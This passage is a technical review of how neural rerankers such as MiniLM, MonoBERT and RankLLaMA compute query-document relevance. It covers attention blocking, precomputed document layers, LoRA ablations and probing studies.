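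The findings are less certain for MonoBERT-large, the model for which Zhan and colleagues proposed a first stage that encodes query and document separately. Most of its recognisable matching heads lie in layer 9 or above, so the disagreement may come partly from comparing different models. But its most important head by integrated gradients is 1.9, where the mask kept an exchange between query and document. This is weaker evidence of early exchange than it seems, because the head's importance could come from attention in other directions and the masks were least reliable for this model.

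Even in MiniLM, the early exchange between query and document may not be necessary, because later heads can still match words by their original embeddings. Blocking only the attention between the two texts, before the softmax and in progressively more layers from layer 0 upwards, would show how late the exchange can start without changing the ranking. If the ranking held up until the block reached layer 4, the exchange in layers 0 to 3 would affect the score without being necessary.

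Vast and colleagues describe the early layers inconsistently. In their main analysis, they find that the query and document exchange information from the early layers onwards, but in discussing future work they summarise the first step as "Query and document independent contextualization". Both statements can be true only if the early exchange occurs but is not necessary for the ranking.

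## Whether encoding, comparing and scoring can be separated

A reranker's work could divide into three steps. In encoding, tokens take in context from their own text. In comparing, information passes between query and document. In scoring, the model turns the finished comparisons into one number. The trained MiniLM runs encoding and comparing together, exchanging information between query and document from its first layer. It may not need to start the exchange so early, and if it could start later, encoding and comparing could be separate steps.

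"Separable" can mean several things, so it helps to apply three tests at each cut:

- Location: the components that do the two jobs are in different layers.
- Blocking: in a trained model with nothing else changed, closing the exchange between query and document on one side of the cut doesn't harm the ranking.
- Replacement: an engineer can compute one side in advance, or swap it for something else, with little loss.

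A bi-encoder passes all three tests at the cut between encoding and comparing, because it compares the two texts only after the network has finished encoding them. A cross-encoder could pass one test and fail another. For example, if later heads can redo the matching done by heads in layer 0, the model fails the location test but passes the blocking test.

### Keeping the texts apart in the lower layers

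MacAvaney, Nardini and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Document Re-Ranking for Transformers by Precomputing Term Representations*, ran a replacement test on the cut between encoding and comparing. Their method, PreTTR, keeps the two texts apart in the first *l* layers of BERT-base, which are layers 0 to *l* − 1, and joins them in the rest:

1. During ranking training, a mask in the first *l* layers stops query tokens from attending to document tokens, and document tokens from attending to query tokens.
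2. Before any search, the engine runs each document alone through these layers and stores the token vectors.
3. When a query arrives, the engine runs it through the same layers once, together with [CLS]. It then joins the query's vectors to the stored vectors of each candidate document and runs the remaining layers as usual.

The researchers tested every value of *l* from 1 to 11 on two collections, WebTrack 2012 (50 web queries) and Robust 2004 (249 queries over news articles). P@20 is the share of the top 20 documents that are relevant. ERR@20 and nDCG@20 are also higher when the ranker puts the most relevant documents first. The times are for WebTrack.

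| Separate layers (*l*) | WebTrack P@20 | WebTrack ERR@20 | Robust P@20 | Robust nDCG@20 | Seconds per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary BERT) | 0.346 | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.436 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.227 | 0.386 | 0.439 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.370 | 0.421 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.318 | 0.226 | 0.366 | 0.414 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.314 | 0.234 | 0.364 | 0.412 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.230 | 0.358 | 0.404 | 0.22 |
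| 11 | 0.338 | 0.194 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.05 |
| BM25, tuned | 0.237 | 0.142 | 0.312 | 0.414 | not given |

On Robust, keeping the query and document apart in the first three layers did not measurably hurt ranking. nDCG@20 dropped slightly at *l* = 4 and then declined slowly, with a statistically significant loss from *l* = 8 onwards. P@20 fell significantly only at *l* = 11. MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that restricting the exchange between the two texts can have a minimal effect on ranking, and that a model with few joint layers still finds relevant documents but has more trouble telling degrees of relevance apart.

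The loss looks more serious when compared with BERT's lead over BM25. On Robust, ordinary BERT beat BM25 by only 0.022 in nDCG@20. That lead was gone by *l* = 7, although the lead in P@20 lasted until *l* = 10. WebTrack has too few queries to reveal small losses. Its ERR@20 was 0.283 at *l* = 1, 0.227 at *l* = 3 and 0.256 at *l* = 6, which looks more like noise than a trend.

### Where the delay becomes too long

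At *l* = 11, query and document tokens can attend to each other only in the last layer, so nothing they exchange can reach the score. [CLS] must represent the whole query in one vector and compare it with document tokens that the query has not influenced. On Robust, nDCG@20 fell to 0.259, far below BM25.

When query and document tokens could also exchange information in layer 10, nDCG@20 recovered to 0.404, or 93% of the ordinary model's score. One layer of exchange, followed by a last layer in which [CLS] can collect the result, was therefore enough to reach that level. MiniLM's matching heads are spread over nine layers, but a BERT model can apparently learn to do all its matching in one layer if it has to.

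On WebTrack, P@20 hardly changed even at *l* = 11. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that WebTrack queries fit more easily into one vector because they are shorter, averaging 2.0 words compared with 2.7 on Robust. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in the kind of text and the number of training queries. Grouping the Robust queries by length would test the explanation, but the researchers report no such analysis. They also tried PreTTR with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more thorough pretraining, and with the six-layer DistilBERT, but only on WebTrack. Neither model performed significantly worse at any value of *l*.

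Engineers care about this cut because it makes reranking faster. Each layer computed in advance saves about 0.17 seconds per 100 documents. The last layer takes only about 0.02 seconds, because it computes only [CLS]. Reranking is therefore 9 times faster at *l* = 10 and 42 times faster at *l* = 11.

Storing the token vectors for WebTrack's 50 million documents would take about 112 terabytes, so MacAvaney and colleagues trained a small network to compress each vector from 768 numbers to as few as 128. On Robust, compression to 256 numbers gave an nDCG@20 of 0.407 at *l* = 8 and 0.398 at *l* = 10, but only 0.313 at *l* = 7 and 0.275 at *l* = 9. Because the scores alternate as *l* increases, the low ones are more likely due to unstable training than to 256 numbers holding too little information about the document for the later layers. We can therefore learn little from these figures about how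 much of the encoded document the comparison needs.

### Computing the document in advance through every layer

A search engine can process documents in advance without PreTTR's division between encoding in the lower layers and comparing in the upper ones, because it needs only document vectors that do not depend on the query. Blocking information flow from query to document (*D* ← *Q*) in every layer is enough, and information can still flow from document to query (*Q* ← *D*) from layer 0.

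*DoPR* (Dai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in rerankers built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a document placed before the query receives no information from the query. The score comes from a special token at the end instead of [CLS].

DoPR first runs each document through the model alone and keeps the final vectors of the roughly one in eight tokens that receive the most attention. It then feeds these vectors through the model again, as if they were input tokens, and stores the keys and values that every layer computes from them. When a query arrives, the model processes only the query and the score token, which attend to the stored keys and values. During training, a mask stops document information from reaching the query any other way, so the model learns to put the information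 needed for scoring into the selected vectors.

On eight datasets from BEIR, average nDCG@10 fell from 0.547 to 0.531 with the smallest model and from 0.554 to 0.551 with the largest. Dai and colleagues describe this as keeping 97.1% and 99.5% of the quality of rerankers that read the full document. A stricter measure is the lead over BM25, which averages 0.434 on the same datasets. The two models kept about 86% and 97% of that lead. With the largest model, the time per document on a COVID-19 collection fell from 151 to 19 milliseconds.

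Part of this loss comes from compression. On the TREC 2019 and 2020 passage queries, the smallest model averaged 0.726 with the full passage, 0.725 with 64 vectors, 0.714 with 32 and 0.644 with 4. But short passages are a lenient test of compression. Keeping only the first 32 tokens still gave 0.704, although in a left-to-right model their vectors cannot contain information about later text.

It is less clear whether closing *D* ← *Q* made ranking any worse. Dai and colleagues write a conventional reranker's input with the query first and DoPR's with the document first. If their full-document rerankers also put the document first, *D* ← *Q* was closed in both versions, and the whole loss comes from compression. If those rerankers put the query first, the small loss reflects both changes, and *D* ← *Q* can't have helped the larger models much.

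DoPR passes the replacement test for the document but not the location test. It finishes encoding the document before it receives the query, but it can start comparing the query tokens with the document in the first layer, while those tokens are still taking in context from one another. So an engine's ability to encode documents in advance is no evidence that a reranker compares late.

### Closing the route through the query tokens

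Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023), in *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*, blocked attention in the opposite direction, from the query to the document. In every layer of their model, query tokens attend only to other query tokens. Document tokens can still attend to the query and to [CLS], and [CLS] can attend to everything. The researchers reasoned that the model has to judge whether the document suits the query, and not the reverse.

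They also limited how far document tokens can attend within the document. With a window of 4, for example, a token attends to itself and the four tokens on each side. They started from an already trained six-layer MiniLM reranker and trained each variant for another 100,000 steps. The table gives average nDCG@10 on the TREC passage queries from 2019 to 2022, with BM25 supplying 100 candidates per query.

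| Window within the document | Query tokens attend to everything | Query tokens attend only to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.619 | 0.615 |
| 64 | 0.619 | 0.615 |
| 16 | 0.616 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.615 | 0.612 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.596 |
| 0 | 0.572 | 0.560 |

With an unlimited window, preventing query tokens from attending to the document lowered ranking effectiveness by 0.004. Schlatt and colleagues tested for equivalence, which is better evidence than failing to find a difference, and concluded that the two models score within 0.02 of each other. That margin still allows a real loss of 0.01. On longer documents, with a window of 64, the restricted model scored slightly higher (0.590 against 0.582), but the test did not establish equivalence.

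In the MiniLM-L12 circuit, matching heads write at the query's "wellesley" and late heads carry the result from there to [CLS]. The restricted model cannot use this route, because the query's "wellesley" receives nothing from the document and its vector is the same for every passage. The match must arise at the document's "wellesley", or in [CLS] after it has collected information from both texts. Schlatt and colleagues did not trace which. Since the ranking is almost as good, the route through the query tokens seems to be one of several solutions rather than a requirement of the task.

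DoPR supports the same conclusion with the opposite setup, keeping *Q* ← *D* and blocking *D* ← *Q*. The two studies used very different networks, so they don't prove that a single BERT model could rank with either direction alone. But neither direction seems indispensable to ranking in general.

The results with narrow windows help show how much encoding a comparison needs. With a window of 0, a document token cannot attend to any other document token, which Schlatt and colleagues liken to a bag-of-words model. The likeness is not exact, since [CLS] can collect context from the whole document and pass it back to the document tokens a layer later. The restricted model still scored 0.696 on the 2019 queries, while Dai and colleagues list BM25 at 0.506. This reranker therefore kept most of its advantage over BM25 with very little direct encoding of the document.

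### The limits of retrained models

PreTTR, DoPR and the sparse models were all trained with the restriction in place. Their results show that a network can learn to rank well that way, but not that an ordinary cross-encoder, trained without the restriction, works the same way. For example, PreTTR can rank without any exchange in layers 0 to 2 even if ordinary BERT models use those layers for matching.

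If an experimenter blocks a connection in a finished model, the immediate loss in ranking quality shows how much that model relies on the connection. If the experimenter then retrains the model with the connection still blocked, the remaining loss shows how hard the connection is to replace. The two losses are easy to confuse, but the first can be large when the second is close to zero.

The QDS-Transformer, an earlier reranker that Schlatt and colleagues describe, relied on a document window size that the task did not require. It was trained with a window of 64 tokens and ranked worse with every other size tested, from 16 to 512. But when Schlatt and colleagues trained a separate model for each window size, the document model with a window of 16 did as well as the one with 64 (0.586 against 0.582).

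The same comparison would be easy to make for the query tokens. Schlatt and colleagues report scores only after retraining, but they started with a finished reranker, so they could also have scored it with *Q* ← *D* closed before retraining began. If the scores dropped sharply and then recovered during retraining, that would mean the original model relied on *Q* ← *D* and retraining had built another route.

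In a separate project, Vast and colleagues similarly used their own findings to build a cross-encoder with only the most important attention directions, arranged in steps. Each text first takes in its own context, then the query collects information from the document, and finally [CLS] collects it from the query. They report much lower latency and better ranking in unfamiliar domains. This is good evidence that a reranker with separate steps can work, but weaker evidence that MiniLM or MonoBERT follows those steps, since PreTTR, DoPR and the sparse models also rank well with quite different connections.

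The replacement test clearly supports separating encoding from comparing, since engineers can build good rerankers in which encoding comes first. The location test points the other way because MiniLM has matching heads from layer 0. The blocking test would show whether MiniLM needs those early heads, but that result is still missing because the published blocking experiments on ordinary models also blocked other connections.

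### Whether MiniLM has a scoring stage

A scoring stage would be a final block of layers that turns finished comparisons into a score without making new comparisons. The last layer of every BERT cross-encoder comes close to this, so finding a scoring stage is informative only if the stage begins earlier.

MiniLM is a good candidate for separation, judging by where its heads are. In the circuit that Lu and colleagues traced, matching heads are in layers 0 to 8, query contextualization heads are in layers 8 and 9, and relevance scoring heads are in layer 10. The contextualization heads spread match information among the query tokens without making any new comparison with the document, so they belong with scoring. The boundary then falls within layer 8, which contains contextualization head 8.10 and three matching heads, and layers 9 to 11 would form the scoring stage.

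But Lu and colleagues traced only the effect of added words. On natural passages, Vast and colleagues found heads in layers 9 and 10 that still seem to compare the texts. Head 9.2 may match words by meaning, and heads 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11 may detect non-relevance. If these heads affect the score, comparing continues after scoring has begun. Head 10.11 would be especially hard to reconcile with separate stages because it runs in parallel with the scoring heads, so anything it writes at the query tokens could reach [CLS] only in layer 11.

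The gradients and masks show information moving towards the query tokens in layers 8 and 9, but they do not show whether this is new information from the document or matches that the query tokens share among themselves.

A test would have to block the exchange only in the upper layers. Vast and colleagues always blocked from layer 0 upwards, so any block that reached layer 9 had also removed the matching in the layers below.

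Lu and colleagues' regression is the closest thing to a replacement test. It replaces everything after matching and still orders documents much as MiniLM does, which is consistent with a fairly simple scoring stage. However, the regression's errors could come either from a more complicated scoring step or from comparisons that the 13 matching heads don't make, and only the second would be evidence against the boundary at layer 9.

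MiniLM therefore probably has a scoring stage for the word matches that path patching can trace. But comparing may well continue into layer 9 or 10 for matches that depend on context and for possible signs of non-relevance.

### Overlap in MonoBERT-large

MonoBERT-large fits the idea of separate stages less well. Most heads that react to relevant passages are in layers 9 to 23, and the learned mask kept an exchange between query and document as late as head 22.4. But the [CLS] vectors of relevant and non-relevant passages start to give different predictions soon after layer 18, so comparing and scoring seem to overlap for several layers. The evidence for the late comparisons is limited because it comes only from attention patterns and this model's less reliable masks.

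Vast and colleagues conclude that [CLS] in MonoBERT-large collects raw signals from both texts and refines them in place. If so, a feed-forward step at [CLS] could compare the query with the document by combining information about each within the vector that becomes the score. No boundary between layers would then separate comparing from scoring. PreTTR at *l* = 11 is evidence that a BERT model can learn to compare this way, at least for short web queries, since [CLS] had no other way to combine the two texts.

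### Experiments that could decide

The missing blocking test would start at the top of an unmodified model and work down. An experimenter would block *Q* ← *D* and *D* ← *Q* in layer 10 of MiniLM, then in layers 9 and 10, then in layers 8 to 10, applying the block before the softmax to avoid the leak. If Lu and colleagues' circuit is correct, performance should not drop until the block reaches layer 8. An earlier drop would mean that MiniLM still makes useful comparisons in layer 9 or 10. The test should include queries that share few words with their relevant passages, since a head like 9.2 would matter most for those queries.

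Swapping vectors between runs would test whether the query tokens hold all the finished comparisons. For example, suppose that for one query, documents A and B score 5 and −4 (invented numbers). The model would run on B, but after layer 9 the query tokens' vectors would be replaced with those from the run on A. If the rest of MiniLM only uses finished comparisons from the query tokens, the score should rise to 5, even though the document tokens still belong to B. A rise to 0.5 would mean that the query tokens carry only half of the difference, and that the other half reaches [CLS] by other routes or comes from new comparisons in the last two layers.

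In MonoBERT-large, [CLS] also collects information directly from the document, so the swap should involve the document tokens instead. An experimenter could run the same document with an unrelated query of equal length and copy its document vectors into the original run after layer 18. These vectors describe the document but contain no comparison with the original query. If the score barely changed, the document tokens would not be supplying finished comparisons. The model would have to compare the texts in the query tokens or [CLS], before or after the swap. Also closing *Q* ← *D* and *D* ← *Q* from layer 19 upwards would leave [CLS] as the only place where a new comparison could happen.

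## Whether other rerankers and other domains show the same mechanism

Lu and colleagues traced their circuit in one MiniLM reranker, using MS MARCO passages with single words added. Another reranker might match words with different components, and MiniLM might use different heads for medical text than for web passages. Researchers have compared the three BERT-based models across domains. In larger rerankers built on language models, they have mostly located the layers that matter for ranking and have not traced a circuit.

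### The same components in ten datasets

Vast and colleagues used neuron integrated gradients to rank each model's attention heads and feed-forward neurons by importance, separately for ten datasets. Four are the TREC Deep Learning test sets from 2019 to 2022, whose passages come from the same domain as the training data. The other six cover finance, nutrition, biomedicine, COVID-19 research, news and general questions. The researchers combined the rankings for a set of datasets *C* in two ways:

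$$F(C)=\mathrm{Top}_{1\%}\Big(\tfrac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{NIG}_c\Big)\qquad I(C)=\bigcap_{c\in C}\mathrm{Top}_{1\%}\big(\mathrm{NIG}_c\big)$$

The fusion *F* is the top 1% of components by importance averaged over the datasets. The intersection *I* contains only the components that are in the top 1% for every dataset, so it can be as large as *F* only if all the datasets have the same top 1%.

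For the six unfamiliar domains, the two lists had similar sizes in each layer of MiniLM, but the intersection was nearly empty in both MonoBERT models. MiniLM therefore relies on largely the same components across domains, unlike the MonoBERT models.

The intersection is a strict measure, however, because it includes only components in the top 1% on all six datasets. If each top component on one dataset had an independent 90% chance of being in the top 1% on each of the other five, about 59% would be in the intersection. With a 50% chance, only 3% would. The intersection could therefore be nearly empty even if any two datasets shared half of their top components, so a nearly empty intersection doesn't show that MonoBERT uses a new mechanism in each domain.

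All three models also use the connections between parts of the input consistently on the four TREC sets. In other domains, MiniLM still uses them consistently, especially attention between query and document and attention from [CLS]. In the MonoBERT models, attention from the first [SEP] to the query is important on average but not in every domain.

*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that MonoBERT-large uses additional components in unfamiliar domains. The later study reports the same for all three models, because some components are shared across the six unfamiliar datasets but not across all ten datasets. In MonoBERT-large, these are mainly attention heads in layers 14, 15, 19, 21 and 22. But adding datasets can never increase the number of components shared by all of them, and some would probably drop out even if the four extra datasets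 also came from unfamiliar domains. A fair comparison would add four such datasets instead.

Across domains, what a head does seems to change less than how much it affects the score. In all three models, the heads that attend more between query and document when a passage is relevant also stand out in unfamiliar domains. A head can match words in every domain but affect the score more in some than in others.

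Linear discriminant analysis of the models' vectors separates relevant from non-relevant passages less accurately in unfamiliar domains, and its accuracy rises in later layers. Vast and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a sign that the models rely more on exact matches in unfamiliar domains, which makes passages that merely share the query's words more misleading. Incomplete labels could also lower the accuracy, since some passages that BM25 retrieved and nobody assessed may be relevant.

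### Distillation, size or redundancy

Vast and colleagues offer several explanations for MiniLM's consistency. Its pretraining by distillation may have given it cleaner attention patterns. BERT's pretraining uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, encouraging it to learn the same ability more than once. MiniLM's vectors are also smaller, which leaves less room for duplicate abilities.

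Redundancy could explain why the components identified in MonoBERT vary, even if the model computes relevance the same way each time. If two heads can do the same job, a small difference in the text may change which one is identified as important. Vast and colleagues suspect that the MonoBERT models have more parameters than they need, partly because it was hard to find masks that removed many connections without harming the ranking.

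MonoBERT-base, which shares MiniLM's depth and MonoBERT-large's pretraining, helps to separate these causes.

| Trait | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top components in all unfamiliar domains | Largely | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Leading matching heads still stand out against hard negatives | Yes | Yes | No |

MonoBERT-base behaves like MonoBERT-large on the first trait, so depth is an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are distillation and size, since MonoBERT-base has longer vectors and more parameters than MiniLM. Testing a network with MiniLM's dimensions and BERT's pretraining, fine-tuned on the same data with the same loss, would separate the two.

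Vast and colleagues suggest that the second trait comes from the fine-tuning loss. MonoBERT-large learned from single passages, but MonoBERT-base and probably MiniLM learned from groups of passages. Comparing passages during training could make a model less easily misled by shared words. But MonoBERT-base also has the same depth as MiniLM, so the control cannot rule out depth as the cause.

MiniLM has a more stable set of important components than MonoBERT-base, but shows no visible gain in ranking quality. Over the six unfamiliar datasets, the published nDCG@10 scores average 0.453 for MiniLM, 0.452 for MonoBERT-base and 0.440 for MonoBERT-large.

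### One-way exchange in decoder-only rerankers

Many newer rerankers use decoder-only language models such as Llama, in which tokens can attend only backwards, as in DoPR. The order of the two texts therefore decides which way information can flow between them:

| Order of the input | Possible exchange | Earliest place a match can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Query, then document | *D* ← *Q* | Document tokens |
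| Document, then query | *Q* ← *D* | Query tokens |

If the query comes before the document in a decoder's input, the query tokens cannot collect information about matches as they do in MiniLM, so the decoder cannot contain the circuit that Lu and colleagues describe. It could still detect matches at the document tokens and collect the results in a token at the end of the input.

When the document comes first, MiniLM's route from document to query to a final scoring token becomes possible again, but we can't tell from the attention mask whether a model uses it.

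### Where fine-tuning changes RankLLaMA

RankLLaMA-7B reads the query first and computes its score from the last token. Its makers adapted it from Llama 2 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds a trainable update made from two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

In RankLLaMA, the rank *r* is 32 and α is 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W*, *A* and *B* together have about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Because the update is separate from *W*, researchers can restore the original weights in one part of the network by removing the update there.

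In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) tested single heads, single layers and windows of six layers by restoring original attention weights. "Keep" tests retained the attention updates only in the chosen part, while "omit" tests retained them everywhere else. The feed-forward updates stayed in place throughout. Restoring the original weights measures the effect of fine-tuning a component, whereas zero or mean ablation measures the effect of losing the component altogether.

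The test used 50 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. The original language model scored an NDCG of 0.199 and the fine-tuned one 0.911. No cut-off is given, which suggests that NDCG covers the whole list. If so, a random order would average about 0.21, so the original model ranks no better than chance and nearly all the ranking ability comes from fine-tuning.

The attention updates in layers 10 to 18 mattered most. (The paper appears to count RankLLaMA's layers from 1 to 32, so its layer 10 would be layer 9 in the numbering used for BERT.) Keeping only a six-layer window in this range raised NDCG by more than 0.4, over half of the full gain of 0.712. Omitting layers 13 to 18 caused the largest drop of any window. Layers 14 and 29 stood out in both kinds of single-layer test.

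It is less clear how much of that 0.4 comes from attention, because every keep variant also has fine-tuned feed-forward steps in all 32 layers, which may raise NDCG even without any attention updates. Keeping almost any single layer gave about the same improvement, which suggests that they do. Scoring a variant with only the feed-forward updates would settle the question. The omit tests are stronger evidence for the middle layers, because both sides of the comparison include the feed-forward updates.

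The random negatives are easy to reject, such as a passage about roofing when the query is about vaccines, so the tests mainly locate the updates that help the model recognise a shared topic. The model might rely on other layers to distinguish a correct answer from a similar wrong one.

Perlman and colleagues repeated the tests on a version of RankLLaMA trained for whole documents. The critical region was again the middle layers, about 7 to 16, and keeping it recovered over 70% of the gain. The replication is useful, but both versions start from the same language model.

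### What RankLLaMA attends to after fine-tuning

The researchers also measured how fine-tuning changed attention on 1,000 relevant query-passage pairs. For each head, they calculated the share of attention that went to pairs of tokens with a given property. They excluded attention to the first token, which receives a lot of attention regardless of content. Attention from document tokens to query tokens increased in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words increased in layers 8 to 19 and decreased from layer 20 on.

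Attention between identical words mostly decreased, especially from layer 11 onward. This may not contradict the matching heads in BERT rerankers, because the measure also counts a token's attention to itself and to repetitions within its own text. Fine-tuning could reduce both while strengthening attention between matching words in the document and the query.

Perlman and colleagues compared these changes with the ablations by calculating rank correlations across the six-layer windows. A positive value in the "keep" column means windows with a larger increase in that kind of attention tended to give a larger gain when kept. A negative value in the "omit" column means omitting those windows tended to do more harm.

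| Attention measured | Correlation, keep | Correlation, omit |
|---|---|---|
| Between identical words anywhere | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| To rare words | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| Between document and query | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| From document words to identical query words | 0.92 | −0.92 |

When the measure counts only matches between the two texts, attention to identical words tracks the performance gains as closely as attention to rare words does. This fits with term matching, though here the matching would happen at the document tokens.

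The correlations are less precise than they look because they come from 27 possible six-layer windows, and neighbouring windows share five layers. Any two quantities that peak in the middle of the network would therefore correlate strongly. With windows of three or four layers, the keep correlation for rare words falls to about 0.8.

"Rare" is also defined broadly, with a cut-off at roughly the IDF of the 180th most common word. This mainly separates words such as "the" and "is" from all others, so "college" and "Wellesley" would both count as rare. The result supports a preference for content words, but it doesn't test whether RankLLaMA weights words by how rare they are, as BM25 does.

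The researchers did not alter the attention patterns directly, so it remains unclear whether the changes in attention cause the improvement. Layer 29 might carry relevance information to the last token, as layer 10 does to [CLS] in MiniLM, but tracing that would require path patching.

### Ranking with attention alone

A language model's attention can rank documents even without ranking training. In a method called in-context reranking, the prompt contains all the candidate documents, followed by the query. For each head *h*, the score of a document *d* is the attention that the query tokens pay to it, averaged over the query:

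$$s_h(d)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in d}A_h(q_i\leftarrow d_j)$$

Apart from the averaging, this is the matching score that Lu and colleagues computed for MiniLM's heads. The original method sums this score over all heads, then subtracts the sum for an empty query such as "N/A" to remove attention that a document attracts regardless of the query.

In *Where Relevance Emerges*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ranked documents with five models, using one layer at a time. Ranking quality rose towards the middle layers and then fell. For each model, they chose four neighbouring layers around the peak on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries and tested those layers on nine BEIR datasets, where BM25 averages 0.380.

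| Model | Layers | Best single layer (from 0) | BEIR nDCG@10, all layers | BEIR nDCG@10, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 0.439 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 10 | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 18 or 21 | 0.449 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 18 | 0.447 | 0.471 |

Four middle layers do at least as well as the whole network in four of the five models. The exception is Qwen3 0.6B, where the single layer that scores best on the TREC queries averages only 0.373 on BEIR. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues speculate that which layers are useful depends more on the task in very small models.

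Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, narrowed the search to individual heads. They gave each head a high score if it paid more attention to the relevant document *d*⁺ than to 49 similar but non-relevant ones:

$$S(h)=\frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s_h(d^-)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how sharply the score separates the documents. The researchers averaged this score over 1,000 questions and kept the best eight heads, fewer than 1% of the total. Most were in the middle layers. On 15 BEIR datasets, using only these eight heads instead of all of them raised average nDCG@10 from 0.479 to 0.509 for Mistral and from 0.502 to 0.521 for Llama 3.1 8B.

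The choice of heads hardly depended on the domain. When Tran and colleagues selected eight heads using biomedical, scientific, financial or fact-checking data, at least six matched the original selection. In Llama, selections based on two separate samples of 1,000 questions from the original dataset had 7.3 heads in common on average, so changing the domain altered the selection only slightly more than drawing a new sample did. The comparison of MiniLM with MonoBERT would benefit from a similar baseline showing how much the top 1% changes between two samples from one dataset.

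Removing the last half of the layers left the ranking almost unchanged. This confirms where the selected heads are, but it is little evidence about the role of the later layers, because removing layers above a head cannot affect that head's attention and this method never uses the model's final output. A reranker such as RankLLaMA, which computes its score after the last layer, could still depend on the later layers.

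Training can also change which heads are useful. In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models so that selected heads paid more attention to the more relevant of two documents. After training on 211 queries, the selected heads in the 28-layer model were all in layers 11 to 16, whereas two other selection methods had chosen heads as late as layer 22. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier position to the training. If they are right, pretraining makes middle-layer heads suitable for ranking but does not determine exactly which layers contain the most useful ones.

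RankLLaMA and the attention-based rankers both depend heavily on middle layers, although they read the query and documents in opposite orders. This agreement is suggestive, but the RankLLaMA ablations locate useful changes from fine-tuning, while the attention-based studies find heads whose attention already separates relevant documents from others. Neither shows that these heads form a circuit like MiniLM's.

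### Term statistics inside larger rerankers

Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, looked for the statistics used in classical ranking formulas inside four decoder-only rerankers with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Two are versions of RankLLaMA, and the researchers fine-tuned the other two from Llama 3.1 and Pythia. They ran 500 MS MARCO queries with 100 passages each, averaged each layer's vectors over all tokens, and trained linear probes to predict one statistic at a time.

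The probes could predict the number and share of query terms covered, the mean of the terms' length-adjusted frequencies, and the variance of their TF-IDF values. They could not predict the BM25 score or the sum or maximum of the length-adjusted frequencies.

It is odd that the probes detected the mean but not the sum, because the two are proportional for any one query. A mean of 0.05 corresponds to a sum of 0.10 for a two-word query and 0.30 for a six-word query. Both statistics rank a given query's passages in the same order, so the probes' different results must come from variation between queries.

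BM25 is a sum over query terms, so its scale changes with the query. A reranker only has to order passages for one query, so it doesn't need to reproduce that scale. Subtracting each query's average BM25 score before training the probe would be a fairer test. Averaging the vectors over all tokens could also hide a signal that exists only at the last token, where the model computes its score. The probe's failure to recover the BM25 score is therefore weak evidence against a BM25-like computation.

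The probes cannot test whether the rerankers use this information. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a parallel study by Liu and colleagues that used activation patching. According to that study, language models extract information about the query and document in early layers, process relevance in middle layers, and use particular heads in later layers to produce the judgement. This order broadly resembles the one in BERT rerankers, but it doesn't establish that the middle layers combine term counts with term rarity.

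The probing results were similar across the four rerankers, and in three of them the patterns also held for unfamiliar queries and documents. In the largest, a 13-billion-parameter model, some features changed, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. One might expect the largest model to be the least consistent from the results for MiniLM and MonoBERT, but among the attention-based rankers, the smallest Qwen3 model was the one whose best layers transferred poorly, so size alone does not predict whether a reranker will use the same components in a new domain.
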